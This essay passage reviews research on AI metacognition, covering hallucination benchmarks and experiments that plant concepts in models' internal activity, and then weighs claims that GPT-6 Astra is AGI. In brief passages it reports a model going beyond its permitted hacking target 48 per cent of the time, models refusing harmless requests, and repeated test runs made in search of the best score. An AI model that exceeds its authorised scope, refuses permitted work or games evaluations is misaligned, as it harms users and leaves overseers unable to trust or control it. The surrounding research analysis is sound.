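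In the example above, Model A would answer everything and score 90 − 10 = 80. Model B would score 20 if it answered everything, but 54 − 6 = 48 if it withheld the 40 answers it doubted. Monitoring adds 28 points to B's score, but B still finishes far behind A because the index measures knowledge and monitoring together. Jackson and colleagues therefore also report a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not get right, this is the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. A's rate would be 100 per cent and B's 13 per cent.

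When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39 per cent of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so it scored about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36 per cent correctly but came first with a score of 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but say that it rarely matters, since every model they tested attempted at least 42 per cent of the questions.

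At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, although it answered more questions correctly. It got 68 per cent right and, given its score, about 22 per cent wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11 per cent, so it must have got about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong. It scored higher because it abstained more often instead of answering incorrectly.

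*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of only 4 per cent. Argon was not among the three highest scorers, so it can't have answered more than about 48 per cent of the questions correctly. Carbon's lead may also have been brief, since *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has overtaken it on Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index, which includes AA-Omniscience.

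The scores of 4.8 and 54 come from different versions of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new version, so the two scores probably understate the improvement. There is little sign that developers had trained their models on the public questions, because 86 models scored almost the same on those as on the private ones.

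A good score still doesn't prove that a model examines its own knowledge. The model could have learned to decline any question that asks for an exact date or an obscure legal case. That would be sensible caution, but someone who had never seen the model could apply the same rule.

### Watching what models do

Because animals cannot report how confident they are, researchers let them skip some trials and see whether they skip the ones they would have failed. Ackerman adapted this idea for language models in the Delegate Game. The model first takes a test, which shows what it knows. Then, for each question, it decides whether to answer or to pass the question to a teammate whose record it has seen. If it can detect its own uncertainty, it should pass along the questions it got wrong before.

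Ackerman used statistics to remove the effect of visible clues to difficulty, such as a question's topic and length. The remaining correlation between the models' earlier results and their decisions was weak, never above 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The models' own knowledge therefore explained at most 9 per cent of the variation that the clues did not explain. But earlier results are a crude measure of confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong. When Ackerman instead used how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the options, the highest correlation rose to nearly 0.5.

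Control was often the weaker part. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who had got every question right. Several delegated questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did better than either member would have done alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its previous answer was wrong and has to choose a different one without seeing that answer. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered. Because some models would change their answers anyway, Ackerman also told them, for comparison, that their previous response had been "lost in transmission". The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Three OpenAI models did well on both sets of questions in ways that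 random guessing and the other strategies Ackerman considered could not explain.

Newer models generally did better in both games. The most recent ones in the study date from August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of a model like Gemini 4 Carbon. They do show that a model can have an internal sign of uncertainty that has little effect on what it does.

### Why a fluent explanation is weak evidence

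Language models learn from text in which people describe their own thinking, so a model can write a convincing account of its reasoning without examining that reasoning. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research showing that people, too, often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared what models say about themselves with what they do. The questionnaire covered habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests. For comparison, 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings averaged 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models were somewhat better at reporting how wordy they were, with a correlation of 0.40.

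*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses questions with checkable answers, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's response. In one example, two models predicted that an edit would not change the answer, but it changed from 623 to 622. Training improved such predictions, but experiments across different models suggested that the trained models had become better at predicting behaviour, which is not direct evidence that they could examine the causes of that behaviour.

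A sound test of self-knowledge has to rule out several easier ways of getting the right answer:

- The model may find the answer in the question. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels based on their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the models might not have looked inward at all.
- It may infer its state from what it has already written. A model that keeps mentioning the sea can conclude that it is preoccupied with the sea, as any reader could.
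- It may repeat a stored fact. A model can correctly say that it is a transformer because it learned this in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires that the report would change if the internal state changed.
- It may have become more inclined to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this bias fully explained an apparent ability to detect changes in small open models, although larger models may be different.

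### Planting a thought

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to meet these requirements by changing a model's internal state directly. The experiments, first published in 2025, worked like this:

1. Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. The result was a pattern that represented the word.
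2. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked the model whether it detected one.
3. Lindsey added the pattern to the activity in one layer of the network while the model was responding.
4. Another model judged whether the response reported a thought and named it correctly. The report had to come before any mention of the word, so the model could not have worked it out from its own output.

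At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported no thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Many failures were odd. For example, after Lindsey injected "ocean", one response denied detecting any thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Lindsey warns that failure is still the norm, and that models may invent details such as how a thought felt.

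Another experiment is closer to noticing a mistake. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model compared the word with its earlier internal activity, a check that could also help it catch its own mistakes.

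*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar ability in open models and traced how it works in Google's Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features in the later layers lead the model to answer "no". Unusual activity in earlier layers suppresses these features, which allows the model to answer "yes". In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept early in a conversation and removed it before asking about it.

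| Source | Conditions | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, which also had to name the concept | about 20% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B after the first stage of training only | 40–42% | 42% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B after full training | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same model with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
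| *Latent Introspection* | Injection earlier in the conversation, with a text explaining how a model might detect it | 39.9% | 0.8% |

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. After its first stage of training, Gemma reported detecting a thought about as often when there was none as when there was one. The other rates are not directly comparable, because naming the concept is harder than detecting it. When its tendency to refuse was removed, Gemma both detected and named the concept in only 24.1 per cent of trials.

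Singh and colleagues think a model could pass Lindsey's test just by detecting that something was unusual, because every injection also made the trial unusual. To check this, they told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept, and injected nothing. Two models that had passed the original test, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, often reported an injected thought here too. Even when the possible answers included the prompt, the models could not tell its effect from an injection. The researchers could not test the Claude model that Lindsey had used.

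*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Injections made its models say "yes" far more often to absurd questions closely related to the test, though they did not make the models agree with unrelated questions.

Singh and colleagues also argue that passing a stricter test would not be enough, because a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever internal activity went above some level could detect injections without representing anything about the model's thoughts. This is a strong objection to calling the ability introspection in the full sense, but it matters less for reflective reasoning, where a crude alarm would still be useful if it went off at the right moments. People, for example, often recheck a sum because of a vague feeling that it is wrong.

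The bigger gap is that a model able to detect an injected concept, such as bread, may not notice its own reasoning errors, such as a dropped minus sign. Researchers could test this by checking whether the features that respond to injections also respond to the model's own mistakes.

### Does metacognition need its own design?

Chuprov and colleagues argued in May 2026 that metacognition should become a general principle of AI design. They consider current ways of allocating compute surprisingly rudimentary. Developers usually limit the computation for an answer according to what they can afford, and end training when the loss stops falling. The paper proposes adding a controller that chooses how to handle each problem, and training the whole system to minimise:

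average of (error + α × cost of the chosen method) + β × complexity of the controller

Here α and β set the weight given to saving resources. Suppose a system faces 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones. A small model uses 1 unit per problem but can solve only the easy ones, while a large model uses 10 units per problem and can solve them all. Using the large model throughout would take 1,000 units. If a controller uses 1 unit per problem and always picks the right model, the total is 100 + 80 + 200 = 380 units, with no errors. If it mistakes five hard problems for easy ones, the total falls to 335 units, but the system gets those five wrong, so the savings are worthwhile only if the monitoring is good.

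One objection, for which Chuprov and colleagues cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, is that computing will keep getting cheaper, so there is little point in using it cleverly. They reply that reasoning about uncertainty should make a system more robust at any scale, and that using less compute would make AI cheaper, more accessible and less harmful to the environment. The point about robustness is more relevant to intelligence, since even a very large model will be asked questions it cannot answer and will need to recognise them.

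The evidence that scale alone would produce reflective reasoning is mixed. Newer models did better in Ackerman's games, and the most capable Claude models did best in Lindsey's experiments. But Lindsey found no strong link with capability among the other models, and Jackson and colleagues found that overall ability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that models became able to detect injections when developers trained them to prefer some responses to others.

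That last finding also weakens the case for special designs. Ordinary preference training produced a limited form of monitoring that nobody had designed, whereas Conway-Smith maintains that engineers must build metacognition into AI explicitly because AI does not have it by nature. A separate controller might still work better, but it is not the only possible route.

Another objection is that reasoning models already reflect. They can write out a solution, check it and try another method, or produce several answers and select the best. Chuprov and colleagues reply that this requires even more computation and is often too slow for systems that must react immediately, whereas metacognition would direct computation in advance to where it is needed. But this reply is mostly about efficiency. A reasoning model that spends more computation on hard problems and stops early on easy ones is already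 controlling its reasoning, even if it has no separate component for doing so. Chuprov and colleagues concede that similar methods exist under other names, but say these methods lack a common theory.

Its own case study, on federated learning, does not settle the matter. In federated learning, many devices help train a shared model without pooling their private data. A central server checks the devices' updates and rejects suspicious ones or reduces their influence. This is useful monitoring and control, but the server evaluates contributions from other machines, which is different from a model finding a flaw in its own argument.

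A fixed token budget would help to show whether a reasoning model reflects or only reasons for longer. Researchers could let the model divide the budget among a set of problems, then compare its score with the score it gets when it must use the same number of tokens on each. A higher score would show that it can direct its effort, provided that the length and topic of each problem did not predict the division equally well. Some problems should lack a necessary fact, so that the right response is to ask for it, and others should have no solution, so that the right response is to stop. A model that kept working on the impossible problems until its tokens ran out would show very little control over its reasoning. Such a test is worth building because Burnell and colleagues found that existing benchmarks cover metacognition poorly.

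## Do the alternative criteria give a different verdict from computing power?

GPT-6 Astra is a good system for comparing the criteria. OpenAI trained it on more chips than it had used for any earlier model, two industry leaders said it was or might be AGI, and independent testers published results on the day of its release.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people would probably look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way.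 He cares whether a system can learn and adapt to what its user needs, and doesn't mind whether it does so by changing its parameters or by writing notes to itself.

Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he tied the achievement to training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000. He also promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), while OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day.

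Huang corrected the chip count down by two-thirds without changing his verdict, so the number was weak evidence for it. A chip count also doesn't give total compute, because the same chips perform three times as many operations in three months as in one, and Brockman would not discuss the model's internal details.

In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant an AI able to create a company worth $1 billion, but he did not mention this test in September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly does, which does not make him wrong but is a reason to look for better evidence.

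The AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, looked for that evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper points out that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold, and compares Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. For some of the oldest, including Alan Turing's imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, which Astra formalised and verified.

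### Astra against each criterion

The table uses results from ARC Prize's tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Artificial Analysis (as reported by Live Science). "Sol" is GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model.

| Criterion | What it asks | Evidence on Astra | What the evidence implies | Not tested or not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much calculation did training take? | More than 100,000 GPUs | A very large training run | Total FLOP |
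| Efficient learning | Does it learn new skills from little experience? | Fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of game levels | At least human efficiency in these games | How much relevant experience it had in training |
| Transfer | Does learning in one domain help in another? | High scores in mathematics, cybersecurity and unfamiliar games | Breadth, and perhaps transfer | Any domain kept out of its training |
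| Reflective reasoning | Does it know when it may be wrong, and act on this? | Hallucination rate of 4.2% in OpenAI's test and 51% in Artificial Analysis' | Better than Sol, but unreliable | Whether it notices its own errors of reasoning |
| Abilities of a well-educated adult | Does it match people in ten mental abilities? | No published total (GPT-5 scored 57%) | No verdict | The full set of tests, including long-term memory |
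| Economic value | Does it outperform people at most valuable work? | 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks | Not shown | Whether it can replace people in most jobs |

Astra's clearest success is in efficient learning, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. TNW quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games provide good evidence about efficiency but very little about the range of skills Astra can acquire.

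The evidence on reflective reasoning is harder to interpret. Astra hallucinated less than Sol in both OpenAI's test (4.2 per cent against 12.2) and Artificial Analysis' (51 per cent against 92), but the two tests give very different rates for Astra. Artificial Analysis normally excludes correct answers when calculating its rate, so its 51 per cent does not mean that half of all Astra's answers are false. OpenAI's page also temporarily changed Astra's rate from 4.2 per cent to 2. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed such changes to "benchmaxxing", the practice of repeating a test under slightly different conditions in search of the best score.

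OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is some evidence of control, since a system that recognises it is stuck should stop or ask for help. But a model that has learned to obey its limits can stay within them without judging its chance of success.

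### Ten tasks for an educated adult

Some critics judged Astra by a list that predates it by almost two years. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 on ten tasks and a bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, is the optimist. If AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. They describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Their order suggests this grouping:

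- Ordinary adults: follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- The most proficient people: write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

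A system that passed every task in the first two groups would score only six, and Brundage would lose the bet. To reach eight, it would also have to pass at least two tasks from the last group, which few people could do. The two men agreed only that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality. They did not say that a lower score would rule it out, so the list is much more useful for confirming a claim of AGI than for refuting one. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He is right that no system has shown that it meets the standard, but hardly any person could meet it either.

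Partial evidence is available for a few of the tasks. ARC Prize's games resemble the video game task, but they use simple grids, whereas the task covers "almost any new video game". Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, but a later clarification says a system should succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. OpenAI says Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. The bet requires discoveries with little or no human involvement, so the judges would need to know how much people contributed. OpenAI's launch results include no tests of films, novels, Pulitzer-standard books or screenplays.

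### An analyst firm says yes

Forrester, an analyst firm that sells research to businesses, reached the opposite verdict. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that the firm says it wrote in August 2025. Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools, and predicted that it would arrive in four stages. Forrester thinks Astra has reached the first stage, "competent". In its view, Astra easily meets the criterion for tools but only weakly meets the one for collaboration. It barely meets the one for learning, because it loses what it has learned when the session ends.

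Forrester deserves some credit for fixing its criteria in advance and accepting the result. But its first stage requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which many narrow systems do. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires action across domains.

Forrester also treats two experiments as one. It says Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's harness and wrote its own software libraries as it played. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote those libraries in a separate test, with a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run code.

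### What makes a definition decidable?

Forrester and ARC Prize agree about what Astra did in the games but disagree about whether it is AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that more evidence about a system cannot settle this kind of disagreement. The paper proposes a framework, DAF-AGI, for judging whether a definition is fit to decide a public claim. The framework involves scoring each definition on five criteria and then examining who supports it.

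The framework starts with what a definition counts as an achievement, such as completing tasks, replacing workers, or learning efficiently, and then covers the details that a short definition leaves out. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help each side gets, and the verdict may depend on any of these. Huang's criterion of a billion-dollar company has the same weakness. A person could choose the product and sign the contracts while the AI did the rest, and a single success might owe more to luck than ability, so two honest judges could disagree about the same company.

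The last part of the framework is an audit of authority: who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change it. A financial interest makes a definition less suitable as a public standard, though it does not make the definition false. Huang sells chips, and Forrester sells reports about AGI. ARC Prize also has an interest, since its work matters most while a gap remains between AI and people.

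Aguilera Briones tried the framework on one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Certified |
| Position on a scale of capability and generality | Not certified |
| Profile of mental abilities | Not certified |
| Efficiency of learning new skills | Not certified |
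| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour |
| Nothing, because the term is not fit for a yes-or-no answer | No verdict given |

These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and at least one needs rechecking. The paper's evidence on efficient learning included a best competition score of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI reports 95 per cent for Astra, though without the competition's tight limit on spending. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the demonstration alone, and says others must apply the framework before it can be called validated. The main point still holds, because the table shows the same claim passing or failing depending on what the judge chose to measure.

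### Does computing power meet every criterion anyway?

Chollet and his colleagues designed the ARC tests to be hard to solve by scaling up models, but scaled-up models went on to do well on all three versions. Astra, from OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, scored 98.5 per cent on the first by OpenAI's figures, 95 per cent on the second and 99.9 per cent on the third. Anyone who accepts Sutton's bitter lesson would have expected this. If large, expensive systems eventually meet every criterion, a forecaster might as well use computing power alone to measure progress.

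A common reply is that the cause of an ability is different from the ability itself. Most people can read because they went to school, but schools still give reading tests, because some pupils attend for years without learning to read. Similarly, compute might produce all of a system's intelligence without measuring it.

That distinction is sound, but it could be used to defend any criterion, including a useless one. A criterion is worth having only if it adds information beyond how much compute a system used. For example, it could rank two systems differently from compute or reveal a failure that the compute figure gave no reason to expect.

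The clearest difference in ranking is among Astra's own test runs. Every run used the same trained model, so they all rank equally on training compute, yet their scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. Ranking the runs by inference spending also gives a different order from ranking them by score. With the standard harness, medium reasoning cost $48,090 and scored 38.6 per cent, while maximum reasoning cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 per cent. The 99.9 per cent run, which used the provider adapter, cost $18,817. A model that reasons more before each move, or retains what it has worked out, can waste fewer moves and so cost less to run.

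Other apparent cases are weaker. In December 2025 the company Poetiq's system, built around Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, while the best commercial model scored 37.6 per cent. But Poetiq's system cost $30 a puzzle and the commercial model $2.20, so ranking them by inference spending would have given the same order. The small puzzle-solvers described earlier are better examples because they took so little compute to train, although they could solve only grid puzzles.

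Among leading models, the criterion often disagrees with general benchmarks, but this does not show that it disagrees with computing power. OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Sol at 60.9 and Claude Opus 5 at 63.1. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning, the same models score 62.7, 7.8 and 30.2 per cent with the standard harness. ARC-AGI-3 therefore separates Astra from Sol, which the index cannot do, and ranks Astra above Opus 5, whereas the index ranks it below. But computing power would probably also have put Astra above Sol, and nobody outside the two companies can say how Astra compares with Opus 5 in training compute.

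The alternative criteria have been more useful for exposing failures. Sol scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, by OpenAI's figures, and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Neither its compute nor its ARC-AGI-2 score suggested that it would score so low when it had to explore for itself. Part of the gap is due to limited memory in the standard harness. OpenAI reported a threefold gain when Sol kept its earlier reasoning, but that would still leave it far below 92.5 per cent.

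Astra has failures of its own, including its hallucination rate. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis found it worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. It also ranked well below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. A single figure for compute can't show that a model has improved greatly at one thing and got worse at another.

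The objection is stronger as a point about forecasting. Scores on these tests have risen along with compute for several years, so someone who only wants to know whether next year's models will be better can do fairly well without the tests. The objection would be weaker if compute were not the main cause of Astra's success, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effects of compute, data and training methods. Marcus credits Astra's use of symbolic models of the world, a method he had long urged. In a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called Astra a genuine advance and felt vindicated. ARC Prize did see Astra invent a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game, but describes it as shorthand that Astra made up as it played. A supporter of scaling could therefore claim the same behaviour as a product of training.

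Large systems have also not met every criterion, and the tests they have passed ignore most of what went into preparing for them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviews Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who says that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. Chollet's formula similarly counts relevant knowledge and experience against a system. More training makes such a standard harder to meet unless skill rises faster than the knowledge and experience counted against it. Nobody has calculated Astra's score by this standard.

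Researchers could test the objection directly by taking models whose training compute is known and using it to predict how well each will learn an unfamiliar job, such as running a simulated warehouse. They would then add the models' ARC-AGI-3 scores to see whether the predictions became more accurate. An improvement would show that the scores add information; otherwise, compute would have been enough, at least for that job. Leading companies rarely publish their compute figures, so the experiment would have to use open models, many of which may score too low on the ARC-AGI-3 games to be informative.

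### Who has moved the goalposts?

Critics are moving the goalposts only if they change a criterion for intelligence when a system has met it or is about to, and then use the change to deny the system's success. Writing a harder test for the next generation of models is normal. The table shows what the people in this dispute have changed.

| Criterion | When set | Who decides | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
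| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | December 2024 | Judges whom both accept | Specified the length of biographies; narrowed the proofs task |
| Forrester: first of four stages | August 2025 | Forrester | None that it mentions |
| ARC Prize: ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | ARC Prize | Clarified which harnesses count |
| Huang: a $1 billion company | March 2026 | Nobody named | Left out of his September claim |

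Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, several of which sound more like superintelligence. The complaint about difficulty is fair, but Forrester has the order wrong. The ten tasks date from 2024 and the definition from 2025, so Marcus returned to an older standard. It is still a problem if he chooses whichever standard a new model fails. The choice makes little difference here, because Astra has no published score on the adult definition either.

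Marcus did raise the bar earlier. When Marcus (2022) challenged Elon Musk to a $100,000 bet, he asked AI to pass three of five tests (60 per cent), whereas the later bet required 80 per cent. But the later list also left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which made it easier for software. Both changes came long before Astra. Marcus has also made predictions that could fail. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

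ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not invent that reason for its refusal in September. It did clarify a rule after seeing results, when OpenAI complained that the standard settings handicapped Sol. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. This clarification helped OpenAI, so ARC Prize was not moving the goalposts against it.

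For its next benchmark, ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. It can fairly use these tests to judge later models. But if it cited a failure on one of them as the reason Astra was not AGI in September 2026, it would be applying a standard that did not exist at the time.

People can also lower the standard for AGI. Huang dropped his own test between March and September, and by Roytburg's count he had already declared AGI twice before. Musser says researchers used to redraw the boundary to keep machines out, while AI companies now try to erase it. But many people now use "AGI" for what its early advocates would have called superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, keeps the older meaning. He thinks AGI arrived with language models, which were poor at many things but could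 attempt almost anything. By that standard, Astra is not a milestone, because much weaker models had already qualified.

### Is there anything to declare?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to choose between computing power and the other criteria, because AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and which changed the world at once. With AGI, by contrast, no level of ability is obviously the one that matters, and a new technology affects the economy only as businesses build products, retrain staff and change how they work, which took decades for electricity and computers.

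Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that people care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have but define it by properties of the system, even though the effects depend heavily on how people use it. They conclude that anyone who defines AGI as a system that transformed the world can identify it only in retrospect. Brockman's remark about looking back in a few years is surprisingly close to this view.

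Financial markets give their view some support. Halperin argues that investors who expected AI to cause very rapid growth would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. According to Roytburg, Astra barely moved these rates. But investors may be wrong not to expect rapid growth.

Measurement is still useful if we reject the milestone. OpenAI restricted Astra's more advanced hacking abilities because tests showed that the model had crossed a cybersecurity threshold. No one had to settle first whether Astra was AGI. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's position well, since the decision depended on a specific ability and its likely use.

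*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) proposes replacing AGI with a different long-term goal for the field. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and they are unaware of most of what they cannot do. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

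They say a useful goal has to be achievable, consistent and possible to assess, and that popular definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. They propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

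Part of their case depends on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But most of the problems the theorem covers have no pattern to learn. Real problems share a lot of structure, which is why training in one domain sometimes helps in another. The theorem therefore does not rule out a system that is good at most of the things people care about.

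Goldfeder and colleagues' own definition also has trouble meeting their third requirement. They reject OpenAI's definition because assessing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but assessing theirs would also require someone to decide which tasks are "important" and measure how fast a system learns each one. Their measure would give Astra a strong result in unfamiliar games and leave nearly everything else untested. Chollet's definition leads to much the same result, because it also concerns how efficiently a system learns. Goldfeder and colleagues call that definition inconsistent mainly because it describes human intelligence as "general", but this disagreement over a word would not change which experiments to run next.
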